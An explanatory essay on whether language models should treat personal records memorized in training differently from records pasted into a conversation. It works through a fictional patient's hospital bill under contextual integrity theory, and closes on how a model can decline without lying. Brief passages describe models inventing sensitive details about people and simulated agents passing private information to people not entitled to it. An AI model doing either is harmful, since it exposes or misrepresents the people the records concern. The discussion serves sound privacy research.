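# How language models should handle sensitive personal records learned in training and records supplied in a conversation

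## How a personal record reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People give these chatbots a great deal of personal information, including blood-test results, tax letters and details of quarrels with landlords. When a chatbot produces a private detail about someone, two common explanations are that the developer trained the model on text containing it, or that someone put it into the conversation. The two cases differ in where the information is stored and what anyone can do about it.

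### Training and the weights

A model consists mostly of numbers, usually billions of them, called weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates how training sets these weights with the example of a model learning to complete the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights, over millions of sentences, until the model ranks likely words such as "right" or "around" highest.

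Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and much of its text comes from the web. In a training-data summary required by California law, OpenAI says its datasets contain trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers then refine the model with human ratings and worked examples. Part of this later work is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, so a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its patient letters runs the same kind of risk as a developer that crawls the web.

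Personal records mostly get into training data by accident. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says in its policy on training data that it does not look for information about particular individuals, but that some of what it gathers will contain names, contact information and biographical details. OpenAI says it leaves out known websites that aggregate personal data, removes duplicates, and runs a tool that masks personal details in the rest. Personal details in a leaked document on an obscure page would reach the model only if all of these filters missed them.

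Both companies stress that a model does not keep its training text the way a database would. This is correct, since the model contains no file that an engineer could open at a person's name. But its weights can hold enough to reproduce particular training passages or facts, an effect known as memorization (the section on extraction covers how often this happens). OpenAI itself says that ChatGPT may sometimes give personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet. Personal information that a model can produce from its weights alone is a *stored record*.

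In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) investigated where two open models of about eight billion weights each would store such a record. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. They took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and searched for a minimal set of layers that still yields "German" when the layers in between carry values from a prompt about a different person. For most facts, a single layer was not enough, and the necessary layers were often not adjacent. Usually at least one other set, deeper and longer, could also produce the answer. An engineer who blocks one set may therefore leave the model able to retrieve the fact through another.

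*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), by contrast, reports single neurons that act as access points to a named entity, in seven models from five families. Suppressing one of these neurons makes the model fail on facts about that entity, and the same neuron responds to misspellings of the name and to its forms in other languages. The two findings are compatible, because facts accessed through one neuron can be stored in many places. However, both papers illustrate their results with names like Merkel and Paris, and information about a woman who appears on one web page may be stored differently.

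A record stored in a model's weights is also harder to manage than an ordinary record. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can read or cite knowledge in the weights directly, or move it to another model, and that updating it tends to have side effects. A model may also recall a fact when given a name but fail to recall the name when given the fact. The stored record has no source or date attached, and tracing an answer to the document behind it is itself a research problem. *DataDignity* (2026) had to train models on fabricated documents so that the correct source was known.

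The same weights normally serve every user of a model, so a record stored in them is as accessible to a stranger as to the data subject, the person the information is about. Removing a specific fact from the weights typically takes additional training or specialized methods and often reduces the model's general ability, according to *Co-LMLM* (2026), which proposes moving facts into a separate editable store. Anthropic says it will make a reasonable effort to correct false personal data in Claude's answers when people ask, but that a correction may not always be possible for technical reasons.

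Because a language model predicts likely text, it will often make up a plausible birthday, employer or debt for a person about whom its weights hold no information. Such a detail is an *invented record*, though it may happen to be true of somebody. Readers usually cannot tell an invented record from a stored one in a single answer, because both are written in the same confident prose without a source.

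### The context

The context is everything the model is given when it answers: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, attached files, search results and any notes from earlier conversations. Personal information in the context that comes from a user, a developer or a connected account is a *supplied record*.

As the model processes this text, it computes temporary values that it uses to write the reply. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls these values activation memory and notes that they make the supplied text available for new questions without changing the weights. The values disappear when the session ends. The company may well keep a log of the chat, but that is an ordinary file that people can read, search and delete. A supplied record also usually has a known origin, because it appears in a particular message from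 a particular account.

In practice the line between the two kinds of record can be hard to see from outside. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, use the example of John Doe's address. A document in the context contains it, a user asks for it, and the model gives it. That looks like a leak from the document. But if someone removes the address from the document, asks again and still gets it, the weights must have held it too. The researchers turn this comparison into a measure. Let *D* be the context, *d* the passage taken out, *x* the question and *y* the next token of the answer, given the answer so far. The influence of the passage is then

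$$\left|\log p(y \mid D, x) - \log p(y \mid D \setminus d,\, x)\right|$$

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to *y*. A value near zero means the passage made almost no difference to that token. Summing over all the tokens gives the influence on the whole answer. The calculation needs the model's full output probabilities, which developers of closed models restrict, so an outsider with a chat window can only do the cruder version and ask twice.

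A supplied record does not always override a conflicting one learned in training. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore context that contradicts what they learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models and found that they lean more towards the memorized answer when they are larger or when the question concerns a frequently mentioned entity, though model families differ greatly. The wording of the question could also substantially change which source a model followed. The trend for entities suggests that models will generally follow a pasted document about an obscure person, though this is an inference.

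One way to find the source of a model's answer is to ask the model. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models and simple facts such as capitals and chemical symbols. In most conditions, at least 92 percent of runs gave both the expected answer and the expected source. Removing or swapping the document after the model had answered never changed the reported source. Copying in the internal values from another run with the same question and answer but a different document changed it every time. The report therefore draws on traces left by the earlier computation, which makes it better than a guess made after the fact. The paper does not establish that such reports are reliable in general, and a chatbot's remark that it "found this in your file" remains weak evidence of where the information came from.

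A record supplied in a conversation can also become training data. For personal accounts, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Anthropic trains on conversations when users have opted in, and its listed sources of training data also include chats that users submit as feedback or that it has flagged for breaking its rules. Information someone typed to get help with a letter may then contribute to the weights of a later model, unless the company filters it out.

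### Web searches and saved memories

Two further cases feel to the user like things the model knows. Physically, both belong with the context.

A *retrieved record* is personal information that the model fetches during the conversation, most often by web search. The search tool returns text, the software places it in the context, and the model answers from it. Unlike a stored record, it comes with the address of its source and often a date, and if the website takes the page down, later searches should eventually stop finding it. Unlike a supplied record, it does not come from anyone in the conversation.

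The second case is saved memory, which is also a supplied record. A user mentions an illness in March, and in June the chatbot allows for it when suggesting recipes. The model's weights have not changed; the software has added a note to the new conversation. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes relevant information from past conversations being added to new ones. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, its programming assistant, begins each session with a fresh context and loads its memory files into it.

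The delay matters because users may forget what they supplied or not know that the system kept it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their own data and donated it to research. Only 4 percent of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some indirect ones, but too few to explain the imbalance. They found that 28 percent of the entries held personal data as European law defines it, and 7 percent held data in its specially protected categories, mostly health. About a third of the participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive details unless asked. These shares are approximate because a language model labelled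 the entries, and it agreed with human annotators 74 percent of the time on a sample.

Users can at least read saved memories and delete them, though deletion sometimes takes effort. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and OpenAI advises removing the memory, the original chat and any other source, such as a file or a connected Gmail account.

### Sensitive information, private people and public figures

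The records that matter most here concern health, finances, identity numbers, private contact details, criminal history and sexuality. Laws and company rules differ on which records count as sensitive. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has an article on the *Processing of special categories of personal data*, which covers health, sex life, ethnic origin and beliefs, among other things, but not financial information. A separate article covers criminal convictions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's one-page guide to state law, *What Is “Personal Information”?*, counts financial information as sensitive. Among company rules, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* sets out what Claude may save between conversations.

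| Information | GDPR | California guide | Claude's saved memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Special category | Sensitive | Only if the user turns it on |
| Sex life, sexual orientation | Special category | Sensitive | Not listed by name; probably as for health |
| Finances | Not a special category | Sensitive | Never account numbers |
| Government identity numbers | Not a special category | Sensitive | Never |
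| Criminal history | Separate article | Not listed; public court records fall outside personal information | Never |
| Email address | Not a special category | Personal, not listed as sensitive | No rule stated |

The last row shows the limits of any such list, since an email address that is harmless on a business card is dangerous when a stalker has it. Neither legal list singles out contact details, but OpenAI says it trains its models to decline requests for a real person's address or contact information.

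It also matters whose record it is. A senator's voting record and declared income are public business, and a model that refused to discuss them would be a poor reference work. A private individual has no such public role and may appear in training data only once, in a document they never meant to publish, while public figures appear thousands of times. The division is not clean, since a senator's medical file is still sensitive and an unknown person can be in the news for a week.

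### Maria Keller's hospital bill

Maria Keller is a fictional private individual, and one document of hers will serve as the example from here on. It is a hospital bill showing her name, a diagnosis and an unpaid balance of $4,310. Under the GDPR the diagnosis belongs to a special category and the balance does not; the California guide treats both as sensitive. The bill can reach a model in four ways:

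- (a) Someone leaked a copy onto the web, and a crawler collected it for the training data.
- (b) Maria pastes the bill into a conversation.
- (c) Her landlord pastes it into a conversation.
- (d) The model runs a web search, which finds the leaked copy.

In case (a), the model may reproduce the bill correctly, garble it, or have retained nothing, and even if it retained nothing it may still name an illness and a sum. Any user could be the one asking. In case (d), the answer comes from the same leak, but the model can read the page and could link to it. In cases (b) and (c), the pasted text is identical and the model processes it in the same way. These two cases differ only in who sent the bill and why, which the model can judge only from the conversation.

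Suppose the next message in each case is "What does Maria Keller owe, and for what?" The question and the true answer are the same every time. Should the model's reply depend on how the bill reached it?

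## Contextual integrity and what it says about each route

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, holds that people's privacy is intact when information about them flows according to the norms of its social setting. Her theory is called contextual integrity. She rejects the view that a model should keep quiet about the diagnosis in Maria Keller's hospital bill, however the bill arrived, simply because a diagnosis is private. She also rejects the view that nobody can object when a model repeats a page from the open web because the page is already public.

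In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which the prominent theories of privacy handled badly. The article relied on norms about what information fits a setting and norms about how that information may travel from there. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) illustrates the first kind with a patient, who can properly tell a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) then described the right to privacy as a right to the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than a general right to control it or keep others from it.

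Nissenbaum calls a setting such as health care, education or friendship a "context". The term "social setting" avoids confusion with a language model's context, which is the text the model reads.

### Five features of a flow

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every information flow by five features:

- the data subject
- the sender
- the recipient
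- the type of information
- the transmission principle, or the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient

Contextual integrity describes people by their roles. It matters that a recipient is a doctor, because doctors have particular training and duties. The transmission principle is the least familiar feature, but it has common examples, including consent, confidentiality, a legal duty, a sale, and reciprocity, where each side learns about the other.

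A description of an information flow is ambiguous if it omits any of the five parameters. In an example from *6.6.3 Privacy*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. The sender, data subject and type of information are the same in both cases, and only the recipient and transmission principle differ.

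The legal lists of sensitive information in the GDPR and the California guide sort records by type, which is only one of the five features that contextual integrity considers. A developer can use the lists to see that Maria's diagnosis needs care, but not to decide whether a model should reveal it to the person asking.

### How a flow passes or fails

In the first of two stages, the evaluator compares the flow of information with the settled norms of its setting. A priest who passes on a confession breaks the norm of confidentiality, so Nissenbaum presumes a violation of privacy. She favours settled norms at this stage because she sees them as a working compromise among many interests. She grants that critics may call this naive, since some norms persist only because they suit the powerful.

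A new practice can overcome the presumption against it, or else the theory would condemn nearly every new technology. The evaluator considers who gains and who loses, then wider values such as fairness and political freedom, and then the purposes of the setting itself. This last step distinguishes the theory. If only interests counted, an employer's wish to hire healthy people might outweigh a patient's wish for secrecy. But patients who expect their records to reach employers may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's and so defeats the purpose of health care. Nissenbaum thinks the same reasoning may justify sending records to public health officials over a patient's objection, to find a toxic chemical or contain an infection.

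### The four routes

Whichever route the bill takes to the model, the last step is the model's answer to "What does Maria Keller owe, and for what?" That answer is a separate information flow with its own five features.

| | (a) Leak in the training data | (b) Maria pastes the bill | (c) Her landlord pastes the bill | (d) Web search finds the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Maria, a patient | Maria, a patient | Maria, a patient and tenant | Maria, a patient |
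| Sender | The model, or the company running it | The same, returning what Maria sent | The same, returning what the landlord sent | The same, passing on a web page |
| Recipient | Anyone who asks | Maria | The landlord | Whoever asked for the search |
| Type of information | Diagnosis and debt | Diagnosis and debt | Diagnosis and debt | Diagnosis and debt |
| Transmission principle | None left; the hospital's duty of confidentiality is not in the weights | Maria's own choice | Unknown; depends on how the landlord got the bill | None that the leaker had a right to set, though the page may show where it came from |
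| First verdict | Breach | Appropriate | Depends on the earlier step | Breach |

Every column involves the same type of information about the same woman. The verdicts differ because the recipient and the transmission principle differ.

Route (b) is the easy case because Maria both supplied the bill and gets the answer. No norm prohibits a patient from getting help with her own paperwork, so refusing would not protect her from anyone.

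In route (a), the information originally flowed from the hospital to its patient, in confidence. The leak broke that condition. After training, the weights at most link a name to an illness and a sum of money, with nothing to mark the link as confidential. The recipient could be a lender, an employer or a former partner. A rule that the model may tell only Maria would not help much, since anyone can type that they are Maria. The second stage of the evaluation does not justify the flow either. An answer would serve the curiosity or financial interest of the person asking, and its only effect on health care would be to give patients another reason to hide things from hospitals.

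Route (d) starts from the same leak and gets the same verdict, even though anyone could have opened the page. In the similar case of court records, Nissenbaum says the evaluator must compare all five features before and after the move from courthouse paper to the web. She is answering the argument that putting the records online changes nothing because they were always public.

But in route (d) the model can look at the page. The page may be a dump of stolen hospital files, or it may be a fundraising page where Maria posted the bill herself to show donors what she owes. In the second case, it is appropriate to tell a prospective donor the sum. If a crawler had collected the fundraising page for training, the resulting record in the weights might be indistinguishable from one that came from the stolen files. A model that answers from its weights therefore has less evidence to judge by than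 one that answers from a page.

Route (c) is the hardest. The reply gives the landlord only information already in the pasted text, so if anyone broke a norm, it probably happened earlier. Maria may have handed over the bill to explain why the rent was late, or the landlord may have opened her post. Nissenbaum mentions that building owners ordinarily expect tenants to disclose their financial standing. That norm might cover the $4,310 but does not obviously cover the diagnosis, so the two parts of the landlord's question could need different answers.

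The landlord's next request may matter more. A letter to the neighbours mentioning Maria's illness would send the information to new recipients, so it is easy to identify as a violation under the theory. Help with planning an eviction around her hospital dates would change only how the information is used, and use is not one of the five features. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta, who has worked on formal versions of the theory, urged her to add use as a feature, and that she is increasingly persuaded.

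A model can also infer information that nobody supplied. Suppose the diagnosis is blacked out in the landlord's copy, and the model infers it from a billing code. Nissenbaum's 2019 article is largely about such inferences. Its best-known example is the American retailer Target, which used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. Shoppers may accept that a shop knows what they bought and still be shocked that it knows they are pregnant. For Nissenbaum, whether an inference is sound has no bearing on whether the result may flow, and the inferred fact must be evaluated separately. By that standard, the model would be giving the landlord medical information, even though the landlord had pasted only a code.

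Contextual integrity does not fit invented records well. Nissenbaum (2007) presents it as a framework for evaluating transfers of personal information, not as a full definition of privacy. A model that makes up an illness for Maria has transferred no personal information, though a reader may still believe the answer.

### Text that anyone can reach

A leak is a clear case of a privacy violation because somebody broke a duty before a crawler collected the data. Much of the personal information on the web was not stolen, but Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) use contextual integrity in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* to argue that training on it can still violate people's expectations.

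Their central distinction is between text that is publicly accessible and text that its writers intended for the public. A programmer who puts a name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub shares them as contact information in a well-defined setting. Some people make social media posts public by mistake, and others publish private emails or somebody's home address out of malice. Training a public chatbot on any of this text changes who receives it. It can also make the information searchable in ways nobody foresaw, and the model becomes an unintended archive of any page in its training data that the writer later deletes.

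Brown and colleagues doubt that asking permission would fix this. Suppose Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie. A developer who removes every message Alice wrote still has her divorce in the data, in Bob's words. Alice therefore cannot protect herself by withholding consent, and Bob cannot properly consent for her. A developer also cannot assume that information is harmless once many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, leaked files about shell companies, for about a year before publication and kept the matter secret throughout. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly intended for public use. A developer could then fine-tune a model on one user's private data, if only that user can access the resulting model.

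Brown and colleagues observe that people keep secrets by judging when to speak, not by forgetting, and they thought the language models of 2022 were incapable of such judgement. That part of the argument is dated, because models have become far more capable since then. However, a model with better judgement may still lack the facts it needs. They also point out that a reader who has only the text often cannot tell whether repeating it would violate somebody's privacy, and a model that recalls Maria's diagnosis from its weights may not even have the text.

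Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, approach the problem through research on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single person's data has much influence on the trained model. Some researchers pretrain a model on web text, fine-tune it on private data under this guarantee, and call the result privacy-preserving, but the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The paper describes a man who posted his phone number alongside technical documents in a report to the government. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could complete the number. In the paper's scenario, a company assures him that its model did not violate his privacy, because his number was not in the dataset it had chosen to protect. Tramèr and his colleagues doubt that this would satisfy him.

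They also consider the objection that the harm comes from the original publication and not from the training. They reply that a model can spread the information much further, and they compare this to doxing, in which someone gathers a person's scattered details and posts them where they are easy to find. Doxing does harm even if every detail was already online. They think whoever trained the model is partly to blame, but they call this a subjective moral argument and leave legal liability aside.

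The comparison with doxing is stronger on harm than on blame, because a doxer chooses a victim while a developer crawling the web targets nobody in particular. The extent of the harm also depends on how readily a model reproduces a detail it saw once, which extraction experiments can test. Avoiding the harm might make models less useful. Tramèr and colleagues suggest training on carefully curated sources or on data whose owners have consented, but they acknowledge that much of the value of pretraining seems to come from huge, barely filtered collections. They left open whether selected text could give similar results.

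Their paper is also relevant to route (b) if the company later trains on Maria's chat. A user who agrees to "share your data to help improve this product" may expect the developer, but not every other user, to see that data.

### How machine-learning studies use the theory

Researchers use contextual integrity to test language models, and several benchmarks build on it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that this work misapplies the theory. They draw four tenets from Nissenbaum's 2019 article and compare nine studies against them.

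| Tenet | Studies that follow it | How the others depart |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy is the appropriate flow of information | 1 of 9 | They count the release of "private" data as a leak, aim to share as little as possible, or equate privacy with obeying a rule |
| Appropriate flows conform with privacy norms | 0 of 9 | Laws, general directives or people's stated preferences stand in for norms |
| Five features define a flow | 7 of 9 | One study uses three features, and one does not mention them |
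| An ethical evaluation decides whether norms are legitimate | 0 of 9 | None mentions the second stage of Nissenbaum's method |

The Keller example shows how such departures could produce wrong scores. A test that counts every mention of a diagnosis as a leak would penalize a model for answering Maria in route (b). A test built on HIPAA, the US law on health privacy, would miss most of route (c), because the law binds organizations such as hospitals and insurers but not landlords. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which can be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. They are just as wary of surveys, since people may dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases even though it serves public health.

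Language models often change their answers when a tester rewords a question or reorders the options. The researchers also found that none of the nine studies dealt with all of these effects, so some results may reflect the wording of the test more than any view the model has of privacy.

The criticism is right about what such studies can claim. But Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would have academics, officials and industry settle norms through deliberation, which leaves testers with no agreed answers to score models against in the meantime. Laws and surveys still provide some evidence of norms, though it is imperfect. Nissenbaum cites both US privacy regulation and survey experiments to show that her five features match what people expect. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not dismiss the nine studies, and ask mainly for more modest claims. A high score on such a test usefully shows that a model agrees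 with a particular law or group of respondents, but not that its disclosures were appropriate.

### What the theory leaves open

Applying the norms of a social setting requires first saying what the setting is. Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that the theory gives no way to choose between competing descriptions. Nissenbaum compares search engine users to researchers in a library, but Google might prefer to call them customers, and advertisers would describe them differently again. In route (c), the landlord could say that the conversation is about rent, Maria could say that it is about her health, and the company could say that it is providing a software service. The second stage has a similar weakness because it brings in many values, from freedom to efficiency, without ranking them.

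Diamantis, a law professor, predicts that in court, companies with money and persistence would gradually win the argument over how to describe the setting. Diamantis cites a similar warning from Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, that an evaluator with bad intentions could manipulate the result, but does not claim that rival theories would do better. The danger is more direct with chatbots, because the company that runs the model writes its rules and also profits from its use.

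Even honest evaluators may disagree about whether an information flow is appropriate. Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe observe in *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons* that communities respond to information flows in very different ways. A chatbot serves many communities at once, usually with the same weights and rules.

Chatbots are also new enough that settled norms may not exist. The theory's usual remedy is to find an older setting with similar people and information, as when a search engine is compared to a library. But a chatbot resembles several older settings, which have different norms. A hospital receptionist would refuse to discuss Maria's bill with a stranger, a reference librarian would hand over anything on the shelf, and a friend good with paperwork would go through the bill with her line by line. Nissenbaum accepts that a suitable precedent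 may be impossible to find. She suggests that the evaluator can then describe the flow by its five features and go straight to interests, values and purposes. Van de Poel (2022) is less confident, and warns in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* that the theory's built-in conservatism may be a problem when technology raises new kinds of moral question.

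The model's own role is also unclear. The table of routes lists the model or its company as the sender, but this is a choice. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu note that researchers often treat a model as a sender without specifying the capacity in which it acts, although roles connect a flow to its norms. If the model is only a channel, like a telephone line, then in route (b) Maria is sending her own bill to herself and there is nothing to evaluate. If the model is a recipient, or represents the company that is one, then Maria already disclosed the bill by pasting it, and what the company does with its copy needs a separate evaluation.

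It may work best to define the model's role separately for each route. In route (a), the company that trained and runs the model has to count as the sender. The model does not fit the role of "channel" because nobody else is sending Maria's diagnosis to the person who asks. In routes (b) and (c), the company receives a copy of the bill, and the model works mainly as a tool for the person who supplied it. Route (d) falls in between because the model did not publish the page, but it found it, read it and picked out the diagnosis.

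## Arguments for and against treating stored and supplied records differently

Under contextual integrity, whether an answer is appropriate depends on features such as its recipient and the conditions under which the information was shared, so where a model got the information matters only indirectly. However, developers have to give a model defaults to use before anyone has analysed a request. One option is for the model to work freely with sensitive records that users supply, but withhold sensitive records about private people that it has only in its weights. Good evidence about a particular request could override either default.

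### Arguments for a difference

The *possession* argument is that a user who pastes a record already has it, so answering from that record reveals little and does little harm. The same answer from a record learned in training may tell a stranger something new. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, cites the user's possession of the information as a reason to let them translate, summarize or reformat sensitive text that the user provides.

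The argument works well when Maria wants a summary of her own bill, but less well when her landlord pastes a 200-page medical file and asks for anything interesting. He has every page but may not have found the one line about a psychiatric admission, so the model would be revealing it to him. A defender can reply that the default covers only repeating and reformatting, but that narrows the default considerably, since many people paste documents into a chatbot because they want them interpreted.

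The *evidence* argument is that a conversation usually contains some evidence of who is asking, why, and on what terms someone shared the information, while the weights contain almost none. So a model can judge supplied records case by case but needs a cautious general rule for stored ones. Brown and colleagues found an example in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, where an employee had sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to set up insurance. Anyone reading the email can tell what the number was for, but a model that retained only the name and the number would have lost that information.

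But the evidence in a conversation comes from the user, who may lie. Even an honest user leaves a lot out, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what will happen to its answer. The best reply is that a liar who pastes in a record already has it and gains some help with it, while a liar who extracts a stored record from the model gains the record itself.

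The *accuracy* argument doesn't depend on a concern for secrecy. A detail from the weights may be garbled or invented, and the answer comes with no source to check it against. A false claim about someone's health can hurt them as much as a true one. A model should therefore be more cautious about stating a sensitive detail from its weights than about repeating one from a supplied record. Suppose the landlord asks about Maria without pasting any records and is told that she has epilepsy, when the hospital actually treated her for a broken wrist. He may refuse to renew her lease over an illness she never had. This argument covers invented records, which contextual integrity handles poorly.

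Records supplied in a conversation can also be wrong. A tenant may have paid a bill last week that the record shows as unpaid, or the landlord may have forged the bill. But if the model misreads a pasted page, the user can catch the mistake by looking at the page. A model with web search could check what it recalls from training, but checking a private person's diagnosis online means sending that person's name and supposed illness to a search engine.

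According to the *notice* argument, people can object to the use of a record only if they know about it, and people whose records are in training data usually do not, so the model should protect them by default. Anthropic trains partly on freely available web pages and datasets from other organizations, and a person mentioned in either would have little reason to suspect it. Tramèr and colleagues add that people often underestimate how much information about them is on the web.

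People may not know that a model learned their records in training, but they also may not know when someone else, such as a landlord, pastes their records into a chatbot. This lack of knowledge is a better reason to treat users' own records differently from other people's than to treat stored records differently from supplied ones. Even users may not notice where their own records end up. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a user who shares medical information to get health advice, after which the system's memory carries it into a setting with different norms. Persistence is still a reason to treat stored records differently, because a record the landlord pastes normally affects one conversation, while a stored record is in every copy of the model and may be impossible to correct.

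Finally, the *audience* argument is based on the fact that everyone uses the same weights. A chatbot that recalls Maria's diagnosis for a worried friend will also recall it for a stalker who types the same words. The developer is in effect choosing one policy for everyone who might ask, and it has to be acceptable for all of them. A pasted bill is less of a problem because anyone who wants help with it must already have a copy.

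Whether a model should treat stored and supplied records differently depends on how a company deploys it. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on its own records and restricted it to the doctors treating those patients, the stored records would have a small, known audience. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, observe that developers of earlier systems could fit privacy safeguards to a single application, whereas a general-purpose model handles both grammar corrections and medical questions. They recommend deploying models for specific applications, although their concern is the privacy of users' prompts.

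### Arguments against a difference

According to the *misuse* argument, a model can do serious harm by helping with records the user already has, even if it reveals no new facts. The user may have stolen the records, and sorting or summarizing them can make them far more useful to a thief. For example, a thief could paste in 5,000 stolen hospital bills and ask for the names and addresses of all patients with HIV. He already has every fact in the answer, but the list would make it much easier to blackmail the patients. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) makes the general point that aggregation and secondary use carry risks distinct from exposure.

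OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to assume that users have the right to provide what they paste, and leaves misuse largely to measures such as monitoring, because the model will often lack the facts to identify it. This is reasonable for a single letter, since carers, translators and lawyers handle other people's records all day and a model that demanded proof of permission each time would be useless to them. It is less reasonable for the 5,000 bills, where the problem is evident from the request itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, holds that direct harms are generally worse than harms that occur through someone else's free choice. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, and notes that both may have acted wrongly. By that standard,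 a model should still assume by default that users have the right to supply records, but should drop that assumption when the number of people, the way they are selected or the stated purpose suggests abuse.

The *other recipients* argument applies to agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as sending email. Possession makes disclosure harmless only if the answer goes back to the person who supplied the record. An agent often writes to somebody else, so it can disclose a supplied record to someone who has not seen it. Suppose Maria gives an agent access to her inbox and asks it to arrange a later date for the rent. The landlord writes back to ask why. The hospital bill is in the agent's context and would explain the request, but Maria never asked the agent to mention her illness. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) describes simulated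 conversations in which characters played by models gave private information to people who were not entitled to it, as well as to people who were.

In this case a supplied record may be more exposed than a stored one, because the agent has an accurate copy in its context. The developer can still treat the two differently by wording the rule more carefully. The model may use a supplied record freely when answering the person who supplied it, and for the task that person had in mind, but anything it sends to a third party needs a separate judgement.

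The *public record* argument against treating the two differently is that some stored facts should be available to anyone who asks, and a rule against disclosing stored records would block them. Officials declare their finances so that voters can see them, and courts publish judgments so that people can read what was decided and why. If a voter asks which companies a minister owns shares in, refusing protects no legitimate interest of the minister's. The usual reply is to limit the difference in treatment to sensitive facts about private people, as OpenAI roughly does by allowing generally public information about public figures. Published judgments are harder to handle because they may name a private person convicted of a minor offence twenty years ago. A law student needs the court's reasoning and can usually do without the name, but a neighbour who asks about that person by name wants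 the personal details, which have the least to do with the law.

The most principled objection to treating stored and supplied records differently is the *equivalence* argument. If contextual integrity is right, two information flows that match in all five features are equally appropriate. A stored record and a supplied record could match in all five, so origin alone would give no reason to treat them differently. Suppose a doctor on a ward asks a model about a patient's allergies. In one hospital, the model was fine-tuned on patient records and answers from its weights. In another, the software places the patient's chart in the context. It would be odd to say that only the first answer violates the patient's privacy.

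This seems correct as a claim about what is ultimately right, but its practical force is limited because the two kinds of record rarely match so closely in a public chatbot. A model also has to guess at the features, and a record's origin is evidence about them. Similarly, a bank clerk owes every customer the same confidentiality but will treat someone holding an account statement differently from someone who only knows the account holder's name. Accuracy is also not among the five features, yet it gives the doctor good reason to prefer the chart, since a misremembered allergy could kill the patient.

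A model should therefore treat a record's origin as a rough guide to who will receive the information, what context is available about the request and how reliable the record is. When it has better evidence on any of these points, it should use that evidence instead.

### Declining without lying

If a model should withhold Maria Keller's diagnosis, it still has to answer the person who asked. "I don't know" is a lie if the model can produce the diagnosis. "I can't share Maria Keller's diagnosis" is true but suggests there is one to share. A better reply would be "I don't give out medical details about private individuals, whether or not I have any."

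That reply is only safe if the model also gives it when it has nothing to hide. Let *R* mean that the model has a record of Maria's illness. By Bayes' rule, the probability of *R* after a refusal is

$$P(R \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{P(\text{refusal} \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\text{refusal} \mid R)\,P(R) + P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{no } R)\,P(\text{no } R)}$$

Suppose the person asking thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a record exists. If the model always refuses when it has a record, but refuses only 10 percent of the time when it has none and otherwise says it has no information, a refusal raises that chance to about 53 percent. If the model refuses every time in both cases, the chance stays at 10 percent. The decision to refuse must therefore depend on the question, which names a private person and asks about her health, and not on what the model can recall. The drawback is that a user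 who asks about someone absent from the training data no longer gets the truthful answer "I have no information about her."

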